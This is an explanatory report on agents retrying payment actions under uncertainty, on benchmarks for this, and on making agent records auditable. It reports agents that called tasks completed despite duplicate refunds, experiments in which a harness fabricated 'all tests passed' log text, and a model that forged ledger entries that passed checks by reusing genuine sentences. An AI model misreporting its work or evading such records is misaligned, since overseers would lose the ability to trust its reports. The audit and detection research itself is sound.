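Some services let an agent repeat a request safely even when the outcome of the first one is unknown. The agent's software attaches an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request has no second effect. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a web standard for this. The client creates a unique key and the server stores it. If the same key arrives again after the first request has finished, the server returns the earlier result. If the first request is still running, the server returns a conflict error. It also returns an error if the same key arrives with different contents. Adyen, PayPal and Square already use some version of this.

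Suppose the shoe shop's agent requests the refund with the key "return-4417" and the connection drops. If the agent resends the request with the same key, the customer gets $80 once, whether or not the first request arrived.

The server provides this protection, so a key has no effect if the service ignores it. Keys can also expire. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of the company's interface may delete a key after 24 hours, and a request that reuses it then counts as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises clients to stop retrying an unresolved request after 24 hours, with the old key or a new one. It advises them to look up the operation instead, and to contact Stripe if they still can't establish what happened.

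A repeated request can also return an old answer. The same version of Stripe's interface stores the first reply, even if it was a server error, and sends it again for as long as it keeps the key. Stripe tells clients to treat the outcome as unknown after such an error, because the operation may have taken effect. If an agent repeats the call five times and gets five identical errors, they therefore count as one piece of evidence. The newer version instead tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated reply. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored success describes what the first request did, not the present state. If a colleague has since cancelled the refund, the repeated reply still reads "succeeded".

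### The verify-before-retry algorithm

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combine postconditions, verifiers and keys in a wrapper, which is software that sits between an agent and its tools. The wrapper handles each action as follows.

1. Send the action with its key.
2. Read the response. Return "success" if the response is an explicit success and "failure" if it is a definite failure.
3. If the response is ambiguous, for example a timeout, wait briefly and run the verifier.
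4. If the verifier returns true, return "success" without retrying. If it returns false, send the action again with the same key. If it returns unknown, send nothing.
5. Go back to step 2 if any attempts remain, and otherwise return "failure".

The test of the wrapper used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, in a simulator that injected faults at three levels. At the highest level, the chances were 35% for a timeout, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for a conflict. The comparison agent had no wrapper and was told to retry failed calls directly, without checking or using keys. Each method was run 25 times on each of two tasks at each fault level, for 300 runs in total.

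| Task | Fault level | Success, without → with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, without → with wrapper | p-value for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% | 0.0502 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% | 0.0622 |
| Activate customer | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% | 0.0040 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% | 0.0157 |
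| Record invoice | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% | 0.0002 |

At the high fault level, the wrapper reduced the number of runs with duplicates from 18 of 25 to 5 of 25 on the customer task, and from 19 to 5 on the invoice task. The paper calls the reduction significant in every setting. This is an overstatement, because two of the six p-values are slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, but a small one, because all six differences are in the same direction.

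The comparison agent is a bigger problem because it followed instructions to do what the wrapper prevents. Li ran the wrapper's check, without its automatic keys, on four newer models that had no such instructions. The share of runs that did everything exactly once went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, from 74% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 59% to 62% for the weakest model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. It stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5. The stronger models mostly check before they retry, so a wrapper that makes them check adds almost nothing.

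**Checking without retrying.** In a separate experiment on the customer task at the medium fault level, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues added a version that checks after an ambiguous response and reports failure, rather than retrying, if it can't confirm the action. This version succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in about 20%. The full method succeeded in about 72% and produced duplicates in about 28%, while the agent that retried blindly succeeded in about 58% and produced duplicates in about 42%. The gap between the check-only version and the full method is small enough to be chance, but retrying showed no benefit.

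The likely reason is that most of the simulated faults affected actions that had at least partly worked, so retries had little to fix. An agent that never retries would leave many customers without refunds if the service often dropped requests before carrying them out.

The success rates from this experiment are not comparable with those in the table. The paper attributes this to a different run configuration, but the scoring also seems to differ. In this experiment, the success and duplicate rates add up to about 100% for every method, as they would if a run counted as a success exactly when it contained no duplicates. In the main runs, the wrapped agent succeeded every time at the high fault level, even though a fifth of its runs contained duplicates.

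### Where the algorithm can go wrong

The wrapper runs its verifier only after an ambiguous response. If the payment service returns "success" for an order number that does not exist, or labels a partial success as complete, the wrapper passes the false report on. A more careful version would test the postcondition after every consequential action, which would require one extra read each time.

The algorithm as printed can also report failure for an action that worked. The experiments allowed one retry, so if the verifier returns false, the wrapper sends the refund again, runs out of attempts and returns "failure" without reading the second response. If the verifier returns unknown, the wrapper also returns "failure", even though the action may have worked. Neither flaw would have lowered the success rates in the table, because those measure the final state of the simulated world rather than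 what the wrapper reported to the agent. An agent that believed a false report of failure could start the refund over as a new task. The wrapper would be safer if it had a third result, "not confirmed", and read the last response before returning anything.

The key has a flaw of its own. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute it as

k = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time bucket),

where the hash turns its inputs into a fixed-length code and the time bucket is the current time rounded to some interval. Suppose the interval is five minutes. The agent requests the refund at 10:04:58 and times out, and its software restarts and tries again at 10:05:03. The bucket has changed, so the key has too, and the service treats the retry as a second refund. The algorithm avoids this as long as it computes the key once and keeps it, but a key that software recalculates for each attempt fails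 whenever the attempts fall on either side of a boundary. A different agent that takes over the case would also produce a different key.

The opposite error is also possible. If a customer returns two identical pairs from one order and the agent issues two separate $80 refunds within the same five minutes, both requests get the same key and the service drops the second.

AWS's *Idempotency and retries* recommends generating the key once, saving it, and reusing it for every attempt. It warns that a key that changes when the program reruns "defeats deduplication". Stripe suggests a random value or one derived from an ID such as a shopping cart's. For the shoe shop, the return number would work well because it identifies the intended refund rather than the moment the agent requested it.

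### When the first request may still arrive

A retry can pay a customer twice even if a verifier has correctly found that there is no refund. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists three situations in which an agent sees a timeout followed by "not found". The first request may have failed for good, may still be running and take effect later, or may have taken effect without being visible yet. A retry without a valid key completes the task in the first situation and creates a duplicate in the other two.

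Liu and colleagues turn this into a rule for when a retry is justified:

AdmitRetry = ProtectedReplay ∨ for every w in W: [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)].

W is the set of all situations that fit what the agent has seen, and ∨ means "or". A retry is justified if its key guarantees no second effect, or if, in every situation in W, the first attempt has ended and changed nothing. Whether a retry is justified depends on the evidence behind the decision, so an unprotected retry that does no harm only by luck is still unjustified.

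Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem without a key or a limit on how long requests can take. For example, a refund request might time out at a service that does not accept keys. The request may never arrive, or it may arrive after a long delay. An agent that always completes the refund in the first case must eventually resend the request, say within ten minutes. Every query returns the same result in both cases until the delayed request arrives, so the agent also resends in the second case. If the delay is longer than ten minutes plus the service's display lag, the customer gets two refunds. An agent that waits an hour before resending can still cause a double refund if the delay is long enough.

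In Li's experiments, six strong models created duplicates in 0.5% of runs when a write had worked and only the reply was lost. They did so in 56% of runs when the timed-out request was still on its way and landed 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending created a duplicate, nearly always because they waited for the documented display lag, which is unrelated to how long a request might take. In 90% of runs with duplicates, the agent reported the task as completed.

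Waiting works when the delay has a short, known limit. Software that waited 120 seconds before checking did everything exactly once in 99% of runs with the 90-second delay. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and a task took about 50 simulated minutes on average. Li then changed the services to accept a key with every write and had software attach the keys, which raised the success rate to 94% and cut the time to a minute and a half.

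The remaining duplicates came from agents that handled keys inconsistently. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced duplicates. In two more, the agent invented a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

So it seems better for software, rather than the model, to keep track of keys. Liu and colleagues found that a key's label alone can mislead a model. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key for a timed-out request and a second, invalid key. When the prompt labeled the invalid key "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 cases and retried with the invalid one in 11. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

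Software can also help a model choose the next step. Zhu and colleagues gave two models a set of interrupted tasks and blocked any action that could cause a violation in a situation the evidence had not ruled out. The models completed 9 of 58 tasks when they chose actions on their own and 30 of 58 when a planning program recommended each action. A simpler program may work as well. In a separate comparison without language models, three simpler controllers completed as many cases as the planner, 28 of 37.

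### Outcomes that do not exist yet

Somebody could look up all the results discussed so far, at least in principle, but some payments have no result for days. According to Stripe's *ACH Direct Debit payments*, it can take up to four business days to learn whether a debit from a US bank account has succeeded. If such a payment succeeds after checkout has finished, Stripe generates a separate event. Before the result is known, the shop cannot find out from any query whether it will get the money. An operation is *final* once its pending result has been decided, although a later dispute can still undo its economic effect.

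The shop has to decide what to do in the meantime, and some choices, such as shipping the goods, are hard to reverse. Sharma's FinalityBench tests this decision with 321 tasks, each an order with a pending card payment. The agent receives the case at second 120 and must ship by second 600 or lose the customer. The simulation continues to second 1,800, so events after the agent's decision also count.

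The processor, ledger, order-tracking software and bank feed store the messages from the hidden log differently, so the same fault looks different in each. If a settlement message arrives twice, the processor overwrites "settled" with "settled", the ledger posts the money twice, and the bank feed shows two lines without indicating that they are the same payment. An agent can recognize the duplicate only by comparing the ledger or the bank feed with the processor.

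The agent can read a system, which takes one second, or query the hidden log itself, which takes five. The log query returns the payment's result, or "unknown" if the payment is still pending. This query is authoritative, and message faults cannot distort it. The agent can also wait, submit the payment again, or end the case by shipping, refunding, writing off the debt, handing the case to an analyst or closing the file.

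Ninety of the tasks form 45 pairs of "twins". When the agent receives the case, all four systems look the same in both twins and the authoritative query returns "unknown", but one payment will later settle and the other will fail permanently. An agent that ships immediately in both cases will be wrong about one of them.

The twins needed several corrections before they were identical. A settlement generates messages to four systems and a failure to only one, so the two tasks drew different random numbers and got different faults, which revealed the result. Before the corrections, only one of the 45 pairs passed the test for identical views under all five random seeds. Afterwards, all of them did. Sharma verified only the starting view, so an agent that waits and rereads might still find a difference before the result exists.

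**Scoring in money.** An agent's score is the shop's final position on the order:

cash − cost of goods − liability − dispute fee − escalation fee.

The cost of goods is 60% of the order's value and counts only if the goods ship. The liability is any money the shop holds beyond the value of what the customer received. Any liability adds a $25 dispute fee, and handing the case to an analyst costs $18.

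For a $100 order that ships and settles, the shop ends up with $100 − $60 = $40. If the order ships and the payment fails, the shop loses $60. Suppose the agent submits the payment again under a new key without waiting for the first result, and both payments settle. The shop then has $200 in cash, $60 in costs, a $100 liability and a $25 fee, which leaves $15, or $25 less than if it had charged the customer once.

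Sharma subtracts each score from the reference's score, which is computed with access to the pending payment's eventual outcome. The difference, called excess loss, leaves out losses that were unavoidable even with that information.

### Which policies did well

Sharma ran eight hand-written policies and the reference on every task under five random seeds, for 14,445 runs in total. The "finality gate" does nothing irreversible until the authoritative query returns a result, and it also includes the three mechanisms of Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues. The ship-early policy releases the goods as soon as the ledger shows an entry for the payment. That entry appears when the shop submits the payment, long before the payment settles.

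| Policy | Exactly right, single run | Exactly right in all five runs | Mean excess loss | Mean excess loss on twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finality gate | 85.4% | 85.4% | $31.37 | $103.91 |
| Ship early | 65.7% | 32.7% | $163.61 | $253.53 |
| Read and decide in a loop | 54.0% | 17.4% | $128.19 | $116.97 |
| The same, with a second look before acting | 53.5% | 17.4% | $129.61 | $116.97 |
| Fixed rules with repeated checks | 34.0% | 6.9% | $204.54 | $146.69 |
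| Majority vote of the four systems | 33.5% | 16.2% | $229.06 | $171.02 |
| Random | 21.5% | 21.5% | $258.78 | $252.59 |
| Read the processor once | 14.0% | 14.0% | $298.84 | $226.73 |

The ship-early policy ranks second by accuracy but last on the twins, where it loses only 94 cents more than random choice, so the two are effectively tied for last. Most payments in the full set of tasks settle, so shipping early usually works and looks like good judgment, though it is only a bet that the payment will settle. On the twins, the policy loses $113.07 when the payment settles and $393.99 when it fails.

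Averaging the two halves of a pair equally amounts to assuming that half of such payments fail, which would be an alarming rate for a real shop. On the twins that settle, the finality gate does worse than shipping early, with a loss of $199.42 against $113.07. On those that fail it loses only $8.40. If a share f of payments fails and the losses stay the same, the two policies lose equally when

113.07(1 − f) + 393.99f = 199.42(1 − f) + 8.40f,

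which gives f ≈ 0.18. Below a failure rate of about 18%, shipping early would lose less money than the gate on orders like these. The paired score is good at exposing a policy that gambles, but it can't tell a shop whether the gamble is worth taking.

The policies that repeatedly read the four systems did much worse when Sharma counted only tasks they got right under all five seeds. The loop fell from 54.0% to 17.4%, and the fixed rules from 34.0% to 6.9%. These policies were right when the message they needed happened to arrive, and each seed lost different messages. The second look didn't help, because rereading the same system at the same moment returns the same answer. The gate's score didn't change, because it ignores the feeds that the faults affect. The random policy's score didn't change either, so a stable score alone doesn't show that a policy is good.

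Nearly all the gate's losses came from payments that became final only after the shipping deadline. It was never exactly right on these and lost an average of $245.16 on each. It was fully right on six of the other eight kinds of task. Sharma tested 45 combinations of the cost of goods, the dispute fee and the escalation fee. The gate beat every policy without a gate in all 45, though the order of the middling policies often changed.

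Much of the gate's success comes from having a perfect source of information that takes five seconds to consult, which few shops have. Sharma acknowledges that the benchmark shows the value of an authoritative answer more than any skill in weighing conflicting evidence, because the winning policy never has to weigh it.

Sharma also tried five language models on 86 runs. Two open models hit the provider's usage limits in almost every run, which left three Gemini models. Gemini 3.6 Flash was exactly right in 93.0% of runs, the same as the gate, but its mean loss was $13.99 against the gate's $6.30. Gemini 3.1 Pro was exactly right in 87.2% of runs, with a mean loss of $13.82. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was exactly right in 64.0%, with a mean loss of $82.83.

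The models used the authoritative query in 99.6% of runs. The prompt did not tell them to prefer it, but it did say that a submitted payment has no outcome until the processor produces one, which is a strong hint. The models acted irreversibly before a payment was final in only 0.4% of runs, so their losses came from too much caution. The runs were easier than the full benchmark, as the gate's score of 93.0% shows, and they cover one vendor, one prompt and two seeds. They show that some models can find the waiting strategy, but they are too few to rank models or to predict what an agent would do without such a convenient query.

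### Ship now or wait?

Take an order for $100 with goods that cost $60, and suppose that payments like this one settle 90% of the time. If the shop ships now, it pays for the goods either way and receives the money nine times in ten:

0.9 × $100 − $60 = $30.

If it waits until the payment is final, it ships only when the payment has settled and otherwise keeps the goods:

0.9 × ($100 − $60) = $36, less the cost of the delay.

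Waiting is therefore worth up to $6, the expected loss from a 10% chance of losing $60 in goods. If the delay costs more than that, for example in storage or faster delivery to make up the time, the shop should ship now.

In general, with price V, cost of goods C, settlement probability p and delay cost D, shipping now is worth pV − C and waiting is worth p(V − C) − D. The difference is (1 − p)C − D, so when shipping now would be profitable on average, waiting pays only if

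D < (1 − p)C.

The price does not affect this condition, because the seller collects it in the same cases under both policies. It still determines whether shipping now makes sense, which requires p to be greater than C/V, here 60%. If p is lower, the alternative to waiting is not to ship at all.

| Chance that the payment settles | Ship now | Wait, before the cost of delay | Most that waiting can be worth |
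|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $39.00 | $39.60 | $0.60 |
| 95% | $35.00 | $38.00 | $3.00 |
| 90% | $30.00 | $36.00 | $6.00 |
| 80% | $20.00 | $32.00 | $12.00 |
| 60% | $0.00 | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| 50% | −$10.00 (better not to ship) | $20.00 | $20.00 |

Waiting is most valuable at 60%, where shipping and refusing are equally good for the shop. At 99%, waiting is worth only 60 cents, so an agent that always waited for certainty would lose the shop money on almost any order with an impatient customer.

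The main risk of waiting is often that the customer will cancel. If that happens with probability q, whether or not the payment would have settled, and a cancelled order is worth nothing to the shop, waiting is worth $36 × (1 − q). This falls to $30 when q is one in six. The break-even cancellation rate is about 8% at a 95% settlement rate and 1.5% at a 99% settlement rate.

A deadline reduces the value of waiting further, because the result may not arrive in time. Suppose there is an even chance that it does, and that the agent ships anyway if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth halfway between $30 and $36, or $33, so the shop should accept at most $3 in delay costs. (This assumes that a late result is no more likely to be a failure. If failures tend to take longer, silence at the deadline is itself a bad sign, and the agent should lower its estimate.)

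The finality gate does not ship an order if its payment is still pending at the deadline. That was reasonable in the benchmark because, judging by how the other policies scored, about half of the payments that became final after the deadline settled. At that rate, shipping a $100 order loses $10 on average. At a shop where 90% of such payments settle, refusing to ship would give up an average of $30 per order.

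The same arithmetic limits how much a shop should pay to find out a result that already exists but is hard to see. If an analyst charges the benchmark's $18 fee, the failure rate is 10% and goods cost the shop 60% of the sale price, handing an order to the analyst saves money only when the order is above $300, even if the analyst always finds the answer. While the payment is still pending, the analyst can't find the result because there isn't one yet.

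These averages leave out chargebacks on settled payments, which a few days' wait would rarely reveal. They also treat each order separately, so they give no upper limit on what the shop could lose if many payments failed at once.

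## What makes a record independent of the agent

A query to the payment account is good evidence because the payment service, not the agent, keeps that account. But someone who looks into a disputed refund weeks later may have only the agent's log. The *harness*, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, usually writes this log. If the harness leaves out a refund, or records one that never took place, the log can still be consistent, so rereading it can't confirm that it is right.

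### What hash chains and signatures protect

Engineers can protect a log against later edits by storing a hash of each entry, since any change to the entry changes its hash. In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Suppose entry 12 in the shoe shop's log records an $80 refund, and someone later changes the amount to $8. The stored hash h₁₂ no longer matches the entry. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute and replace every hash from entry 12 onward, so an outsider can be sure of catching the edit only if they had already saved one of the originals. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows that the key holder signed exactly this text. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the protection of an agent's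 records as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed.

Even the strongest protection on this scale covers an entry only after the harness has written it. If a tool returns an error and the harness writes "refunded $80", the false entry still gets a valid signature. If the harness writes nothing, the log has no signed entry for that call.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can verify even when the log is false. They added a hash chain to the log of the coding harness aider and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a paragraph the model never wrote, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because it detects only changes made after an entry is written.

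Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. It found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log written by the harness, and the other thirteen had no append-only log. A model from another vendor gave the same classification for fifteen of the sixteen and also found no record that an outsider could check independently. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, so it excluded Claude Code, for example.

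### Missing entries and altered ones

Logs can have gaps even when nobody has tampered with them. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, and found that 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent had refused 35 of the missing calls, 21 because the model sent several calls in one reply and 14 because the model included an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. It returned the refusals to the model but saved neither the calls nor the refusals. The other two missing calls are unexplained. The refused calls were probably attempts that had no effect, so losing them is less serious than a missing refund. Still, an investigator would not know why the model had suddenly changed course.

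Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice deliberate changes by copying 115 records and removing, rewriting or adding one item in each copy. Readers saw either the original or the altered copy and had to decide whether anyone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
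|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five originals as altered. The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions, so cruder tampering would probably be easier to detect.

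Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude flagged as doubtful 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so it flagged incomplete records less often.

Given a log and two files supplied by the researchers, the models still correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words. A reader can therefore describe a run correctly and confidently without being able to tell which parts of the log justify that confidence.

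### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues placed a separate logger at both points. It recorded all traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. In the strictest test, the harness could not write to this log and could reach the model only through the logger. A program then checked the log and the harness's own record against each other.

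For that test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs with three harnesses. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It correctly reported missing items in 15 of the clean records, because SWE-agent had dropped real calls from them. With two more harnesses added later under the same rules, the program found 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged no clean record for invented or rewritten content.

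In an earlier, less successful test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of those 37 contained a final tool output that the harness had never sent back to the model. Adding more exceptions reduced the number of flagged clean records to one. A company that sets up such a ledger for a new harness will probably need a similar period of adjustment.

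Dai and colleagues also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. Entries with newly written text never passed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence did. In the shoe shop, this would mean copying a real "refund succeeded" entry to cover a second refund that never happened. A one-line fix blocked all 50 later attempts but caused a few false alarms on one record format.

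According to the paper, the ledger shows what the model and its tools output, but not whether any of it was true. If the payment service returns "success" for an order number that does not exist, the ledger will contain an exact copy of that false response.

Dai and colleagues tested a version of this problem. They changed a failing test's output to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the same false line. But the ledger also held the test process's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide, and there were no alarms in 14 control runs. For a refund, the payment account would provide the same kind of check.

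Whoever operates the logging system could tamper with the ledger. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. These copies cover only model traffic, so they would not reveal a change to the logged exit codes.

### When records can settle a claim

An overseer usually wants to know about many actions at once, such as whether every refund in March had a matching return. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, such a claim is *auditable* only if four things are specified before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The rule has three possible verdicts:

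- **Supported:** evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action, and every one complied.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one relevant action broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

Zhao proves when the third verdict, "undecidable", is unavoidable. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including the records it left behind. A rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The same-records lemma states that if a claim is true in one world and false in another, and both worlds leave the same records, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

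The rule uses only the records, so it must give the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

Zhao derives three conditions for support from this lemma. The first is *coverage*. Suppose the shop has only the agent's log, and every refund in it has a matching return. Now suppose the agent had also made one more refund, which had no matching return and which the harness left out of the log. The log would be the same in both cases, so a sound rule can never return "supported" from that log alone. The shop needs a record that would have changed if the extra refund had happened.

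*Authorization* matters when the policy requires human approval. An independent record must show that a person approved this particular action, including details such as the recipient and the amount. Otherwise, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved it.

A protected log can still fail Zhao's condition of *completeness*. If a refund is never logged, the signatures and hash chain over the other entries remain valid, so the log passes every cryptographic check.

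Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a firm's agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim covers only external emails with attachments in March 2026. Each one had to fall within a grant, which is a permission that named the recipient and the attachment's hash and that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every external delivery.

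| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings record no emails |
| Email tx-19: the server logged an approved grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged a matching delivery at 10:02:15 | This email complied |
| Email tx-23: the agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
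| Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

The server's log contains no grant for tx-23 or tx-31. For tx-23 this proves a violation, because the log was complete for that period and would have contained the grant. For tx-31 the grant may have been in the hour of the log that was lost. The chat confirmation for tx-23 doesn't count as a grant, because the agent's own interface wrote it and the policy required a grant from the server.

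One email without a matching grant is enough to contradict the claim. To support it, an auditor would have to match every March delivery in the gateway's log to a grant and have reason to believe that no email could bypass the gateway.

Zhao assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. The fabricated paragraphs in the aider experiment show that a harness can do both. The three conditions still hold without this assumption, because dropping it only adds possible worlds, which makes support harder to reach. But dropping it weakens the finding about tx-23, because people share the agent's account and only the agent's own log ties that email to the agent. Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

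### Receipts signed by the receiving service

In the email case, the gateway provides an independent record because every message has to pass through it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol, Sello, for getting similar records from every service an agent calls.

1. The agent sends the payment service its request with an authorization token. The token contains the shop's public encryption key, and its issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
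2. The payment service checks the token and makes or refuses the refund.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the result, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the shop can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public append-only log.
5. The shop later searches the log with a code computed from the token, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

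Neither the agent nor its operator holds the payment service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. This separates Sello from schemes such as the one in *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), where a component running beside the agent signs the receipts. Figuera groups all seven rival systems in the survey with those schemes, but also reports that one of them, Signet, lets a tool server sign its responses with its own key. Creating a Sello receipt takes about half a millisecond, and each one is under half a kilobyte.

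A signed receipt proves what the payment service reported, so a service that wrongly returns "success" would presumably also sign a wrong receipt. Even so, the receipt would help the shop find out whether a tool gave the agent wrong information. The shop can hash the response in the agent's log and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If the two hashes match, the harness did not alter the response.

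Missing receipts are harder to interpret. An agent that did nothing and an agent that used only services that don't issue receipts both leave an empty log. The operator of the public log could also return only ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt. The shop might notice this only if other services should have seen the same action but have no receipt for it.

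The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera acknowledges that adoption in 2026 is zero and suggests that it might grow through regulation or through payment networks that settle only when a service issues a receipt. For refunds, the benefit would be modest because a shop can already check its payment account, which is maintained by the same company that would issue the receipt. Receipts would add more where a service offers no way to look up past actions.

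### Asking the bank directly

Financial auditors have long checked a company's records against those of third parties, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the current US standard on such confirmations, the auditor should choose the items to confirm, send each request directly to the third party and receive the reply directly. The auditor should also check that the address is right and treat a reply from a different address as a warning sign. A form that leaves the amount blank may give better evidence than one that asks the bank to agree to a stated figure, though fewer recipients may respond. For cash, an auditor can instead view the account on the bank's secure website.

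These precautions matter because people have forged confirmations. Russell Wasendorf, who owned the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, stole customers' money and made fake bank statements to hide it. According to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), Peregrine's auditor let the company's staff prepare the confirmation request and name the recipient. She mailed it to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled, and he forged a bank employee's signature to confirm the false balance. Peregrine's 2011 financial statements overstated its position by more than $215 million.

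The industry's self-regulatory body, the National Futures Association (NFA), made a similar mistake. Its president told the US Senate that the NFA had mailed its own requests to a post office box listed in a supposed bank letter (Roth, 2012, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*). The replies in 2010 and 2011 confirmed inflated balances. In July 2012, the NFA learned in a phone call with a bank manager that Peregrine's account held about $5 million. Peregrine had claimed more than $220 million (CFTC, 2012).

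The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A* that auditors of Parmalat, an Italian food company, had relied on a forged confirmation of €3.95 billion at Bank of America. According to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*, the bank denied having such an account when the auditor asked for information.

After the Peregrine fraud, the NFA proposed that brokers give regulators read-only online access to their bank balances, so that the figures wouldn't pass through anyone at the broker. The same precaution applies to agents. If a shop checks a refund by following a link or looking up a refund number that the agent supplied, it may find a genuine refund that belongs to another customer. The shop should look up the refund by its own order number, using its own login to the payment service.

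### When two records are one source

Peregrine's auditor and the NFA each held a written confirmation from what looked like the bank. But according to a separate complaint by the CFTC (2013), mail from both was intercepted through one post office box, so the two confirmations amounted to one source. Staff had based Peregrine's ledgers and daily reconciliations on the forged bank statements, so those records matched the statements and were also false.

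One test for independence is whether a single fault could make two records wrong in the same way. Suppose a payment service sends a message about each refund, and one message in 100 is wrong. If the shop's ledger and its order-tracking software receive separate messages with unrelated errors, both will be wrong about one time in 10,000. If both receive the same message, both will be wrong one time in 100, and their agreement adds no evidence that the message was correct. A second language model that reads only the agent's log isn't a new source of evidence either.

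To find out whether the customer received the $80, a shop might rank its sources roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Source | Who writes it | Who can alter it | Where its information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from the customer's bank | The customer's bank | That bank | The credit it posted |
| Payment account, viewed directly | The payment service | The payment service | Its own processing |
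| Receipt signed by the payment service | The payment service | Nobody unnoticed, once it is in the public log | The same processing |
| Shop's ledger | The shop's accounting software | Shop staff, and the agent if it has access | Messages from the payment service |
| Order-tracking software | The shop | Shop staff, and often the agent | Often the same messages |
| Ledger outside the harness | Whoever runs the logging system | That operator | The responses sent to the agent |
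| Agent's log, signed or not | The harness | The harness, before it signs | The same responses |
| Agent's closing message | The model | The harness | The model's reading of those responses |

The payment account and the signed receipt count as one source for whether the refund went through, because an error in the payment service's processing would affect both. The shop can rarely check with the customer's bank directly, so it would normally have to ask the customer.

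The ranking also depends on the question. The outside ledger and the signed receipt are the best evidence of what the payment service sent the agent, while the customer's bank provides none.

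## Matching the agent's record against independent records

*Reconciliation* means matching two sets of records item by item, in both directions, and explaining every difference. Bookkeepers have long done this with a company's cash book and its bank statement. The cash book may list a check the recipient hasn't cashed yet, and the statement may list a bank charge the company hasn't recorded.

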